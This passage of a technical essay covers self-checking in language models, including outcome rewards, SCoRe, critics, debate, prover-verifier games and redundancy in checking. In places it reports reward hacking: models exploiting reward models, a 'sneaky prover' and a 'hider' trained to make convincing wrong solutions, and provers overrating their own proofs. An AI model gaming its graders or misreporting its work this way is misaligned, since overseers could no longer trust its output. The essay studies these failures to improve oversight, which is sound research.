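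The argument is also mainly about admitting uncertainty. It explains why a model that has detected a possible error might answer anyway. But repairing an error earns a point even under right-or-wrong grading, so the argument doesn't explain why a model would fail to look for an error it could repair.

### Checking as a route to the right answer

Under an outcome reward, a review changes the average reward by as much as it changes accuracy. The review with a repair rate of 20% and a damage rate of 3% lowered the accuracy of a model that was right 90% of the time, but it would add 8.5 percentage points if only half of the first answers were right. Training should therefore encourage such reviews on hard problems and discourage them on easy ones. It should also favour reviews with higher repair rates or lower damage rates, because they earn more reward.

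DeepSeek's training of R1-Zero shows how this credit reaches the checks. For each of the 16 attempts at a question, the company computed an advantage from the attempt's reward $r_i$:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

If four of 16 attempts are right and all are correctly formatted, each right attempt has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training then makes all the text of the right attempts more likely, including any mistake that was later corrected, the check that corrected it, and any check that did nothing. Useful checks can still become more common, because over many questions they occur more often in right attempts than in wrong ones.

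If all 16 attempts at a question are right, every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from that question about which of its checks were unnecessary.

Training could reward checking directly, but something would have to judge the checks. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that DeepSeek avoided neural reward models for reasoning tasks, including models that score individual steps, because the model being trained tended to exploit their flaws at large scale. A model rewarded for checking could similarly learn to write text that only looks like careful checking.

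The simpler reward did lead the model to go back over its work, but the best-known example does not show it correcting an error. While solving an equation with nested square roots, an intermediate version of R1-Zero wrote, "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." It then started again from the original equation. The earlier steps that DeepSeek prints are all correct, and the excerpt ends before the answer. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), an independent study, found that passages where the model reconsiders its work often begin with "wait" or "alternatively".

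In DeepSeek's training, reflection, response length and accuracy rose together. Checking may have improved the answers, but a longer chain of thought also gives a model more room to calculate, so the rise in accuracy doesn't show how much the checking contributed.

### Why training on corrections can change nothing

Earlier attempts to train correction had shown that the reward can rise without the model learning to correct anything. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash two attempts at each mathematics problem. After the first attempt, they told the model that its solution might contain an error and had it answer again. A program compared its answers with the known one during training, but the model had no such help in the tests.

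The table shows how different kinds of training affected the model's accuracy and its repair and damage rates.

| Training | First answer right | Second answer right | Repair rate | Damage rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 10% | 30% |
| Examples of wrong answers followed by right ones | 52.4% | 54.2% | 11% | 7% |
| The same, plus right answers followed by right ones | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |
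| SCoRe, the researchers' own method | 60.0% | 64.4% | 15% | 2% |

Fine-tuning on examples mainly taught the model to keep its answers unchanged, and in one case the model stopped correcting them. Ordinary reinforcement learning led to a similar collapse. When Kumar and colleagues rewarded the second answer, both answers improved, but the second improved no more than the first, and the model soon rarely changed its answer.

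The reason is that two strategies can earn the same reward on the training problems. A model can improve its answer at the second attempt, or it can give its best answer at the first attempt and repeat it. Once the model mostly stops changing its answers, it produces few successful corrections for training to reinforce.

Another drawback of fixed examples is that they contain an earlier model's mistakes. As fine-tuning continued, the model got better at correcting those mistakes but worse at correcting its own.

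SCoRe makes repetition less attractive. In the first stage of training, the researchers reward the second answer while keeping the first answers close to those of the untrained model, so that the reward can rise only through better second answers. In the second stage, they reward both answers and add a bonus to the second:

$$b=\alpha\,(r_2-r_1)$$

Here $r_1$ and $r_2$ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. With $\alpha=2$, a second answer earns 3 points if it corrects a wrong answer, earns 1 if it repeats a right answer, and loses 2 if it replaces a right answer with a wrong one. Over both attempts, a wrong answer followed by a right one earns 3 points, while two right answers earn 2, which could train the model to get its first answer wrong. This does not seem to have happened, since the accuracy of first answers rose from 52.6% to 60.0%.

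Kumar and colleagues report that, on mathematics, a model's review of its own answers lowered accuracy by 11.2 points before SCoRe training and raised it by 4.4 points afterwards. Of this 15.6-point improvement, 14.4 points came from spoiling fewer right answers and only 1.2 from repairing more wrong ones, so the model mainly learned when to leave an answer alone. SCoRe did more for repair in programming. Gemini 1.0 Pro's review of its own programs raised accuracy by 3.0 points before training and by 12.2 points afterwards, mostly because the model repaired more programs.

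Corrections also raised accuracy more than extra attempts did. With 32 solutions per problem, a vote among separate attempts raised accuracy by 7.4 points, while using half of the solutions as first attempts and the other half as corrections raised it by 10.5 points.

R1-Zero began to reflect even though its training had no separate stages and no bonus for corrections. One difference is that it could make and revise several attempts within one chain of thought, which could run to tens of thousands of tokens, and only the final result counted. A reasoning model could still collapse in a similar way, by getting better at reaching the right answer on its first attempt and then checking it without changing anything.

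### How often reflection changes the answer

Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, looked for this pattern in eight reasoning models with 7 to 685 billion parameters. They collected 3,427 attempts at mathematics problems from each. Another model marked every point where the chain of thought reached a possible final answer, and the researchers counted everything after the first one as reflection.

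More than 90% of the reflections did not change the answer, and usually fewer than 2% corrected a wrong one. Reflection used 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. The models also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones, where they had more errors to find.

These figures make reflection look less useful than it is. If most first answers are right, most checks should confirm them. A better measure is the share of errors that reflection removes. Raising accuracy from 80% to 83%, for example, removes 15% of the errors. The method also misses corrections that a model makes before its first answer. If a model writes 17 × 4 = 78, changes it to 68 and then first arrives at 408, the study counts the answer as right on the first try.

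Kang and colleagues also examined what models learn from training on reflection. They took successful chains of thought from reasoning models and made six versions, cut off after the first possible answer, the second, and so on up to the sixth. They then trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B on each version, keeping the total number of tokens the same. Training on chains with six answers raised average accuracy by 4.05 points over training on chains with one. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points of this gain, and later reflection for only 0.3.

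Kang and colleagues suspect that the longer chains help because they show several ways of solving the same problem. The chains may instead have taught the models to check more before stating a first answer, and an answer corrected at that stage would still count as right the first time. The two models learned by imitation, so the result is only indirect evidence about reinforcement learning. But it does show that training on reflection can improve a model's answers without making the model noticeably better at correcting them.

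Most of the evidence so far comes from mathematics. *Illusions of reflection* (2025) also reports systematic failures of reflection on an open-ended task.

### Visible errors and doubt alone

*Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (Kim, Luo and colleagues, 2026) divides the corrections that reasoning models do make into two groups. A correction is reactive if the model responds to a visible error, such as a contradiction or a failed check. It is proactive if the model sees no error but goes back over a step because of doubt alone. Only a proactive correction can fix an error such as 17 × 4 = 78 if nothing later in the working contradicts it.

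The researchers used GPT-5 to find cases where a model made a mistake on a mathematics problem, corrected itself and reached the right answer. The last column of the table gives precision, which is the share of corrections prompted by doubt alone that were made when the reasoning was wrong.

| Model | Reactive | Proactive | Precision of doubts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 19 | 3 | |
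| Qwen3-14B-Base | 23 | 2 | |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 35 | 9 | |
| Qwen3-8B | 576 | 179 | 20.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 484 | 138 | 15.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 475 | 256 | 37.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 471 | 209 | 23.9% |

The last four are reasoning models. The six ordinary models in the study corrected themselves successfully in 10 to 44 of 4,800 attempts (less than 1%), nearly always in response to a visible error. These few corrections matter because reinforcement learning needs some successful examples to build on.

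Most of the reasoning models' additional corrections responded to errors already visible in the text. Such reactive corrections rose from 19 cases in Qwen3-8B-Base to 576 in Qwen3-8B. Proactive correction, whose growth Kim and colleagues emphasise, accounts for 22% to 35% of the reasoning models' corrections.

About three quarters of the doubts arose when the reasoning was right. This is compatible with an outcome reward, because a needless check only uses extra tokens as long as the model keeps its right answer. The doubts may be no better than random, since if a model's reasoning is wrong 20% of the time, doubts raised at random would have a precision of 20%. Testing this requires comparing the precision of each model's doubts with how often its reasoning is wrong.

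Expressing doubt may help a model even when the doubt isn't based on any sign of an error. Kim and colleagues took failed attempts by the two Qwen3 base models, cut them off at various points, inserted a phrase such as "Wait, is that correct?" and let the models continue. About 15% of the attempts then reached the right answer. Without the phrase, the models recovered less often, and hardly ever when 90% of the original attempt was kept. The researchers had chosen the cutting points in advance, so the phrase contained no information about where the error was or how uncertain the model had been. As in Tsui's experiments with "Wait", every attempt in the test was wrong, so the result doesn't show how many right answers the phrase would turn into wrong ones.

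A written doubt may help mainly by getting the model to redo a step, which lets it compare the new result with the old one. Kim and colleagues argue that it helps because uncertainty inside the network cannot affect later text until the model puts it into words. This is too strong, because attention heads let later passes read the activations at earlier tokens.

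## Critics, debates and trained opponents

In adversarial checking, developers instruct or reward a checker to find faults, and the checker succeeds only if it finds a real one. This directly encourages well-founded doubts over idle ones, which an outcome reward does not do. The checker can be a different model or the same model with a different prompt.

When a model reviews its own answer, confirming the answer is as acceptable as changing it. A vote compares final answers without examining the reasoning, so if three attempts at 17 × 24 give 418, 418 and 408, it picks 418, although 408 is correct. A critic that succeeds only by finding a fault would have to check the working, where the only error is 17 × 4 = 78.

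A critic can fail by inventing faults or by dropping real ones in response to a good argument. As with guessing on a test, the penalty for a mistake determines how sure the critic should be before it reports a fault. If there is no penalty for inventing a fault, the critic should report every suspicion. If reporting a real fault earns 1 point and inventing one loses 3, it should report only suspicions that are more than 75% likely to be right. But it then won't report real faults it is less sure of, and a persuasive defence only has to lower its confidence below 75% to suppress a valid report.

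### Objections that people reject

In *The Counterexample Game*, Drucker and Mahowald (2026) had language models play a game that philosophy students play. One player defines a concept, another describes a case that the definition gets wrong, and the first repairs the definition. The researchers started from simple definitions of 20 concepts, such as "A person you like who also likes you" for a friend. In some runs, Claude Opus 4.5 played both parts for ten rounds. In others, three models from different companies took turns at random for 50 rounds.

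Five people (the two researchers and three philosophy graduate students) judged 60 of the counterexamples that Opus had written. They accepted 32% on average, while Opus accepted 60%. Of their 300 verdicts, 108 differed from Opus's, and in 96 of these the person rejected a counterexample that Opus accepted. People therefore agreed with Opus about 90% of the time when it rejected a counterexample, but only 47% when it accepted one.

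Everyone agreed that a stressed professional poker player is still playing a game, and accepted this as an objection to defining a game as an activity done for fun. Opus also accepted children's make-believe as a counterexample to a later definition, citing developmental psychologists and game theorists. Four of the five people rejected that counterexample because they didn't consider make-believe without rules a game.

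The human verdicts are an uncertain standard because the five people often disagreed. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement between pairs of people ranged from 0.10 to 0.38. Opus's agreement with the majority verdict was 0.42, so it ranked the objections roughly as people did but accepted too many. Opus had also written the objections it was judging, which may have made it more lenient.

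Repeating the game did not help much. In the 50-round runs, the average definition grew from 11 words to 95, while its accuracy, as rated by Opus, stopped improving after the second round. The share of objections that Opus rated valid fell from 48% to 9%. Some decline is unavoidable, because the prompt required a counterexample in every round and a better definition leaves fewer real ones to find. But the next model had to revise the definition whether or not the objection was sound, and it often added another exception. The process might have done less damage if the critic could decline to object and the revising model could reject objections.

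Some of the concepts may also have no exact definition, as Wittgenstein argued about games. If so, even a perfect critic would never run out of objections to proposed definitions. Defining concepts is therefore a harder test than checking a calculation, where a critic can establish that nothing is wrong.

Critics have been more useful on simpler tasks. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2022 study by Saunders and colleagues in which people checked summaries for flaws. They found about 50% more when they had criticisms written by a model than when they worked unaided. They could also dismiss any fault the model had invented, which the models in the Counterexample Game had no chance to do.

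### Debate before a judge

In 2018 Irving and colleagues proposed a debate in which two models argue for different answers before a less capable judge, who can be a person or a trusted model. Each debater is rewarded for winning. The proposal depends on the hypothesis that a false claim is harder to defend than to refute. If that is true, honesty is the best strategy, and the debaters will compete to expose each other's errors.

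Suppose one debater argues that 17 × 24 is 408 and the other argues that it is 418. The first can point to the error in the second's working, the line 17 × 4 = 78. The judge then only has to add up four seventeens, which is easier than checking the whole calculation.

Recchia and colleagues report that, in several later studies, judges were more accurate after a debate than after hearing from a single model assigned at random to defend a right or a wrong answer. Judges also became more accurate as the debaters became more capable. But this comparison favours debate, because the single model argues for the wrong answer about half the time. It doesn't show that debate works better than asking the more capable model for its honest opinion.

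In many of these studies, the questions were about a story that the judge could not read in full, so the debaters could help by quoting from it. Recchia and colleagues doubt that this success will carry over to problems that are hard because they require expertise.

Debate also fails if the judge responds to style. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (Wynn, Satija and Hadfield, 2025) describes an experiment by Agarwal and Khanna in which one model stated a true answer calmly and another argued for a false one with confidence and emotion. The judge, also a language model, often chose the false answer with high confidence.

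A debater can have a reason to argue for a wrong answer even when the judge is careful. Recchia and colleagues give the example of a debate about which word is most likely to come next in a text. A model's best guess may depend on thousands of statistical patterns that it can't put into words. If a less likely word is easier to defend, rewarding the model for winning encourages it to argue for that word. The same could happen in other tasks where a model recognises patterns better than it explains them, which might include reading medical images.

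A judge can also reject a wrong answer for the wrong reason. Recchia and colleagues point out that most studies record only the verdict, which doesn't show whether the judge found the actual error. They built five datasets of long solutions in medicine, mathematics, science, programming and Lojban, an artificial language. Experts either confirmed that a solution was correct or marked its specific errors, so researchers can compare a critic's objection with the actual error. On some tasks, experts did better than the best models of early 2025. Models inserted some of the errors on request, and people reviewed and sometimes rewrote them, so these errors may be easier to find than those that models make naturally.

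### Models that exchange answers

In 2023, Du and colleagues introduced a better-known procedure that is also called debate but has no judge or winner. Several models answer a question separately. Each then receives the others' answers and reasoning and writes an updated answer. After a few rounds, the most common answer becomes the group's answer.

This procedure does not reward a model for finding a fault. Wynn and colleagues reused a prompt from Du and colleagues that instructs each model to use the others' reasoning "as additional advice". The prompt also instructs the model to examine all the solutions, but a model can comply by simply agreeing with the others.

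Wynn and colleagues tested ten groups of three models on general knowledge, common sense and school mathematics, and compared the accuracy of each group's vote before and after two rounds of discussion. Accuracy fell in 21 of the 30 comparisons, including all ten on common sense. Many of the changes were too small to distinguish from chance, and the larger ones mostly involved the weaker models. In a group with two copies of Llama 3.1 8B and one of the weaker Mistral 7B, accuracy fell by 6.8 to 8.2 percentage points on all three tests, even though the stronger model had the majority. In groups with two copies of GPT-4o-mini, the strongest model tested, accuracy changed by no more than 2.2 points.

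The models often abandoned right answers after reading flawed reasoning, which is the second way a critic can fail. Wynn and colleagues attribute this to a preference for agreement over challenge. They also cite a study by Yao and colleagues in which disagreement and performance both declined as the discussion went on.

In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) separated the benefit of discussion from the benefit of having several answers. They used five copies of the same model on seven tests, from arithmetic to professional medicine.

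| Procedure | Answers written per question | Qwen2.5-7B, average accuracy | Llama 3.1 8B, average accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One answer | 1 | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Vote among five answers | 5 | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Two rounds of discussion, then a vote | 15 | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Five rounds of discussion, then a vote | 30 | 70.5% | 67.6% |

The simple vote had the highest average, using a third as many answers as the shorter discussion. A comparison using equal numbers of answers would have tested the discussion against a vote among 15. In another version, a central model combined the others' answers in each round, and this did worse than a single answer from either model.

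For Qwen, the gap comes almost entirely from arithmetic, where voting reached 99% accuracy and five rounds of discussion reached only 67%. Without arithmetic, voting and the shorter discussion both average about 73%, and discussion did slightly better on common sense and medicine. For Llama, voting stays about 2.5 points ahead without arithmetic. Choi and colleagues also tested a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters and found that voting still accounted for most of the gain.

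They explain the result with a simple model of how opinions change. Suppose a model's belief is like a set of $A$ votes, of which $\alpha$ are for the right answer, so that it gives that answer with probability $p=\alpha/A$. It reads $n$ answers from models with the same belief and adds each one to its votes. On average, $np$ of these are right, so its expected new probability is

$$\frac{\alpha+np}{A+n}=\frac{Ap+np}{A+n}=p$$

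A model with six of ten votes for the right answer reads five more answers, of which three are right on average. It then has nine of fifteen votes for the right answer, which is still 60%. This share is a martingale, a quantity whose expected value stays the same from one step to the next. A single discussion may move the group towards the truth or away from it, but the average change over many discussions is zero.

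The proof assumes that a model only counts how many others gave each answer. Supporters of debate hope that models also weigh the reasons, and that sound arguments persuade more often than unsound ones, so that the right answer gains support from round to round. Only experiments can show whether models weigh the reasons. In Wynn and colleagues' experiments, several groups did worse than a martingale would predict. Choi and colleagues report that discussion improved when they changed the procedure to give right answers more influence.

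These experiments used small models from 2023 and 2024 that had no training in debate. A model trained to resist bad arguments might do better, but the improvement would come from that training and its rewards, which the basic procedure lacks.

### Training a model to hide errors

In 2024 Kirchner and colleagues trained models against each other on school mathematics. They rewarded one model, the helpful prover, for correct solutions and another, the sneaky prover, for convincing but wrong ones. A smaller model, the verifier, learned to tell the two apart. According to Recchia and colleagues, the helpful prover's explanations became easier to check than those of a model trained only to be correct, with a modest loss of accuracy.

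In *Hide and Seek with LLMs* (AAAI 2026), Zou, Wei and colleagues object that a generator trained against such a rater learns superficial tricks. They had a hider and a seeker compete directly, using the same 4-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-4B, with different prompts for each role. The hider writes a wrong solution to a mathematics problem, the seeker writes a diagnosis, and a third model, which isn't trained further, uses the diagnosis to repair the solution.

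The rewards combine a main goal with a secondary one:

$$R=\max(r_{\text{main}},\,0.05)\times(0.6+0.4\,r_{\text{secondary}})$$

The seeker is rewarded mainly for judging correctly whether the solution is wrong, and secondarily for a successful repair. Leaving aside the rewards for length and format, a correct verdict earns 0.6 if the repair fails and 1 if it succeeds. A mistaken verdict, including a false alarm, earns at most 0.05, which should discourage the seeker from inventing faults. The hider is rewarded mainly for being wrong, and it earns more if the seeker or the repair fails.

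Direct competition made the errors harder to repair. On one set of problems, five models using their own diagnoses failed to repair an average of 56% of the hider's errors, compared with 39% of the errors from a generator trained against a fixed rating model and 27% of those from a generator trained without an opponent. The rating model had given high scores to solutions that contained blatant mistakes or even revealed the error, so the generator trained against it learned to produce them. About 95% of that generator's solutions had this defect, while 93% of the hider's had neither this defect nor a wrong final answer added to correct working.

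Zou and colleagues then tested the seeker on the hider's errors from three sets of mathematics problems. The five models repaired 36% to 53% of these errors using their own diagnoses, and 66% to 70% using the trained seeker's. GPT-4o improved the most, from 36% to 67%.

The comparison behind these gains may have favoured the seeker in two ways. The seeker had trained against the same hider that produced the test errors, while the other models had not. It also had the correct answer during training, and the paper does not specify whether the seeker or the other models had it in the tests. If only the seeker did, its diagnoses could have revealed the answer, and the reward for successful repairs would have encouraged this. When GPT-4o compared diagnoses directly on one of the test sets, it rated most pairs as ties.

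The test consisted of solutions written to be wrong, so it also leaves out the cost of false alarms.

### Checking the critic as well

*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) addresses invented faults directly. The system it describes, also from DeepSeek, writes proofs in ordinary mathematical language and checks them without a reference solution. A reward based on the final answer is of little use here because many of the problems don't have one.

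The researchers first trained a verifier. They collected 17,503 competition problems that require a proof, had a model write proofs, and asked mathematicians to score a sample of them. A complete and rigorous proof scored 1, one with minor errors or omissions 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed one 0. The verifier had to list the faults in a proof and then give it a score. If it gave $s'$ and the mathematicians gave $s$, its reward was

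$$R_{\text{score}}=1-|s'-s|$$

Under this reward, a verifier that gave a flawed proof the right score received the full reward even if the faults it listed didn't exist. The researchers therefore trained a second checker, called a meta-verifier, to judge whether the listed faults were real and justified the score. Mathematicians again supplied the examples. The verifier's new reward was $R_{\text{score}}$ times the meta-verifier's rating, so an invented fault now lowered the reward even when the score was right.

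The meta-verifier's average rating of the verifier's criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's scores remained as accurate as before. These ratings could be too favourable if the verifier had learned to exploit the meta-verifier's weaknesses. The design still has an advantage, because confirming a reported fault is usually easier than finding it.

The researchers then trained a prover, using the verifier's score as its reward. When they asked the prover to write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even when the separate verifier easily found flaws. This resembles the blind spot that Tsui measured, in which models correct an error more often when a user seems to have made it. It is also what one would expect from rewarding only the proof, which does not train the prover to assess its work honestly.

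Shao and colleagues then rewarded the assessment too. If the verifier gives the proof the score $s$, the prover gives its own proof $s'$, and the meta-verifier rates the prover's assessment $m$, the reward is

$$R=0.76\,s+0.24\,(1-|s'-s|)\,m$$

A separate factor, left out here, requires the right format. Assuming that the meta-verifier gives honest assessments full marks, the possible rewards include:

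| Proof | Prover's own score | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Complete ($s=1$) | 1 | 1.00 |
| Minor errors ($s=0.5$) | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| Minor errors ($s=0.5$) | 1 | at most 0.50 |
| Fundamentally flawed ($s=0$) | 0 | 0.24 |
| Fundamentally flawed ($s=0$) | 1 | 0 |

The prover always gets a higher reward for admitting a flaw than for denying it, and a still higher reward for fixing it. It can therefore gain the most by finding and fixing flaws before it finishes.

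The formula doesn't require much caution, though. Suppose a proof is either complete or worthless, and the prover assigns probability $p$ to its being complete. Claiming a complete proof scores $p$ on average, while admitting failure scores $0.76p+0.24(1-p)$. The claim scores higher whenever $p$ is above one half, so a prover that puts the probability at 60% should give its proof full marks. To make it more cautious, the developers would have to penalise false claims of success more heavily than false admissions of failure.

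As the prover improves, its remaining errors become harder for the verifier to find, so the researchers had the verifier examine each new proof many times and used the meta-verifier to confirm any faults it reported. A proof received the lowest score if enough examinations agreed on a confirmed fault, and a 1 if none found a confirmed fault. The researchers sent unclear cases to mathematicians or left them out. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human scoring entirely, and spot checks showed that its scores agreed well with experts' scores.

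For the hardest problems, the system started with 64 proofs and examined each one 64 times. It then revised the best proofs in response to the criticisms and repeated the process up to 16 times, stopping early if a proof passed all 64 examinations. If the examinations fail independently, 64 of them have a 96% chance of catching a flaw that a single examination catches only 5% of the time. But with a false-alarm rate of just 1%, a correct proof would pass all 64 only about half the time. Such a search is practical only if the critic rarely reports faults that don't exist, and the meta-verifier is meant to keep those false reports rare.

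This system scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an American university competition in which the best human score was 90. It solved five of the six problems in the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, and four of the six and part of a fifth in China's 2024 national olympiad. Mathematicians graded these proofs, so the scores don't depend on the system's own verifier. But the problems had been public for months before the paper appeared, and published solutions could have helped.

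Other results are less independent. Shao and colleagues report that proofs improved when the prover revised them up to seven times, and that the proofs it rated highest were much better than average, but both findings rely on scores from the verifier the prover had trained to satisfy. The competition results show that the whole system works, but not how much of its success came from honest self-assessment rather than from the thousands of attempts and checks. The researchers do report that when the prover failed to solve a problem completely, it usually identified the real faults in its proof.

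### Competing voices within one chain of thought

DeepSeek's prover writes and criticises in a single response. Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* that ordinary reasoning models also contain something like a critic. They argue that a reasoning model simulates a conversation between perspectives with different personalities and expertise, and that this partly explains why it does better than a non-reasoning model.

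Researchers compared DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary model built on the same base, on 8,262 problems. They used another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to label the conversational features of each chain of thought. For texts of similar length, R1 was 35 percentage points more likely to ask a question and then answer it, and 21 points more likely to switch to a different perspective. In the chain of thought for one chemistry problem, Gemini identified five voices, including a sceptical one that questioned earlier assumptions.

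To check Gemini's labels, Kim and colleagues gave it transcripts of human debates with the speakers' names removed. It estimated the number of speakers well, and with two speakers it attributed 82% of the words correctly. The test shows that Gemini can tell real speakers apart, but the voices it finds in R1's text may not correspond to anything in the network, since a chain of thought has no countable speakers to check the labels against.

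The strongest evidence comes from changing the activations of an 8-billion-parameter model trained on R1's output. Kim and colleagues found a feature that responds to expressions of surprise in conversation, such as "Oh!", and added it to the activations at every token. The model's accuracy on Countdown, a puzzle that involves combining several numbers to reach a target, rose from 27.1% to 54.8%. Its text also contained more disagreement, checking and changes of perspective. Other conversational features, chosen at random, raised accuracy only about 4 points more than random features unrelated to conversation.

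This shows that the feature can improve reasoning, but not that it does so by creating a second voice. "Oh!" may work like "Wait", which got models to correct more errors in Tsui's experiments. Persistence also helps in Countdown, because a wrong combination is easy to recognise and each new attempt is another chance to succeed. Weakening the feature by the same amount lowered accuracy only to 23.8%, so the model's normal performance seems to depend little on it.

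In another experiment, Kim and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on Countdown with a reward for accuracy and format. Questions and disagreements became more common, although nothing rewarded them directly. They also fine-tuned copies of the model before this training, some on dialogues and others on monologues that solved the same problems correctly. After 40 steps of reinforcement learning, the dialogue version reached about 38% accuracy and the monologue version 28%. The gap was larger for a Llama model of the same size, at 40% against 18% after 150 steps.

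Dialogue may have helped because it contains several perspectives or because it contains more mistakes and corrections. A monologue that leads straight to the right answer gives a model little to learn about checking, like the ordinary training examples that Tsui examined. A fairer comparison would use monologues with as many errors and corrections as the dialogues. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the models were small and the tasks simple.

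Even if the voices are real, they are not opponents like those in a debate or in Hide and Seek. The reward goes to the whole chain of thought, so no voice is rewarded separately for exposing another's error. The voices also share one network, so if it computes 17 × 4 as 78, a sceptical voice that redoes the multiplication may well get 78 too.

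## Redundancy and whether errors are independent

Separate checkers can repeat each other's mistakes too, so adding another one helps only if it catches errors that the others miss.

Suppose each of three checkers misses 10% of errors. If the misses are independent, meaning that a miss by one checker doesn't make a miss by another more likely, the chance that all three miss an error is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. Now suppose that half of each checker's misses come from a blind spot common to all three. The blind spot covers 5% of errors, which none of the checkers can catch. Their other misses rarely coincide, so together they miss about 5% of errors, compared with 0.1% if all their misses were independent.

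More generally, if each checker misses a share $m$ of errors, and a fraction $s$ of those misses comes from the common blind spot, the chance that all $n$ checkers miss an error is

$$P=sm+(1-sm)\left(\frac{(1-s)\,m}{1-sm}\right)^{n}$$

The first term doesn't depend on $n$, so it sets a limit on what extra checkers can achieve.

| Fraction of misses from the common blind spot | One checker misses | Three all miss | Ten all miss |
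| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 10% | 0.1% | 0.00000001% |
| 10% | 10% | 1.1% | 1.0% |
| 50% | 10% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 100% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Even when a shared blind spot causes only a tenth of each checker's misses, three checkers together let through about ten times as many errors as three independent checkers would, and adding seven more hardly helps.

### Von Neumann's majority circuits

In *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, a set of lectures published in 1956, the mathematician John von Neumann (1952) studied how to build a dependable machine from components that sometimes fail. He proposed running three copies of a circuit on the same data and connecting their outputs to a component called a majority organ. It has three inputs, each on or off, and its output matches the state of at least two of them.

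If each copy is wrong with probability $\eta$, independently of the others, at least two are wrong with probability $3\eta^2-2\eta^3$. The majority organ can also fail, with probability $\varepsilon$, so the combined output is wrong with probability

$$\eta^*=\varepsilon+(1-2\varepsilon)(3\eta^2-2\eta^3)$$

With $\varepsilon$ at 1%, combining copies that are wrong 10% of the time gives an output that is wrong 3.7% of the time. Combining three of these larger circuits in the same way lowers the error rate to 1.4%, and further repetition lowers it to about 1.03%. The error rate can't fall below 1%, because the last organ fails that often. If $\varepsilon$ is one sixth or more, repetition makes the output worse until it is no better than a coin toss.

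Using this method throughout a computation roughly triples the number of components for every step in the longest chain of operations. Von Neumann calculated that a chain of 160 steps would take about $2\times10^{76}$ components. He therefore proposed a second method, multiplexing, which sends each signal along a bundle of thousands of lines. The signal counts as on if at least 93% of the lines are on, and off if at most 7% are. This works if each component fails less than about 1.07% of the time. If components fail 0.5% of the time, a bundle of 1,000 lines has a 2.7% chance of malfunctioning, and a bundle of 10,000 lines has a chance of less than one in a billion.

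Both methods depend on components failing independently. In a multiplexed machine, one faulty component can put several neighbouring lines in the wrong state, so von Neumann scrambled the order of the lines between stages. He warned that errors could otherwise grow instead of cancelling out. He also acknowledged that failures in a real machine would depend on each other and on the machine's state, but he did the mathematics for the simpler case of independent failures. Computer engineers later built on his majority organ, and in 1962 R. E. Lyons analysed machines with three copies of each module and voting circuits that can also fail.

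### Votes among sampled answers

It is easy to get repeated attempts from a language model by running the same prompt many times. For a given prompt, the attempts are independent because each run makes its own random draws, but they all draw from the same probabilities. A vote over many attempts therefore finds the model's most likely answer, which is right only if no wrong answer is more likely.

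| Chance of the right answer in one attempt | Vote of 3 | Vote of 15 | Vote of 101 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60%, with one wrong answer at 40% | 65% | 79% | 98% |
| 40%, with one wrong answer at 60% | 35% | 21% | 2% |

A large enough vote among a model's answers will find the right one if the model gives it more often than any single wrong answer. For example, the model could give the right answer 40% of the time and divide the rest equally among three wrong answers. But the right answer has to be the most common one on each question separately. Where the model prefers a wrong answer, a larger vote makes that answer more likely to win. Similarly, voting among three copies of a circuit can't correct a mistake in their shared design.

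Most of the benefit of discussion between models in the experiments above also came from voting, so it has the same limit.

### Another copy or another kind of check

The wrong answer of 418 for 17 × 24 passed the last-digit check, and it would pass a hundred copies of that check too.

Casting out nines is an old way to check arithmetic by adding digits. For 17 × 24, the digits of 17 add up to 8 and those of 24 to 6. Their product is 48, whose digits add up to 12 and then to 3. The digits of the right answer, 408, also add up to 12 and then to 3. Those of 418 add up to 13 and then to 4, so the check rejects 418.

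The two checks miss different errors. The last-digit check misses an error if the answer is off by a multiple of 10, and casting out nines misses it if the answer is off by a multiple of 9. Together they miss only multiples of 90. If errors of every size were equally common, the last-digit check would miss one in ten, casting out nines one in nine, and the pair one in ninety. For example, if someone swaps two digits and writes 480 for 408, the answer is off by 72. Casting out nines misses this error because 72 is a multiple of 9, but the last-digit check catches it.

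A new check adds nothing if it misses every error the old one misses. Checking divisibility by 3 also catches 418, but it is useless after casting out nines, because any error that is a multiple of 9 is also a multiple of 3, so both checks miss it. When a developer is choosing which checker to add, which errors it misses therefore matters more than how many.

### Twenty-seven programs for the same task

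In N-version programming, several teams write a program from the same specification, and the system runs all the versions and uses the majority output. Software engineers have long hoped that different teams would have different blind spots. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether such programs fail independently.

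Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs that decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students were not allowed to discuss the project with each other. The researchers accepted each program only after it passed 200 random tests, then ran all 27 on a million more tests and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

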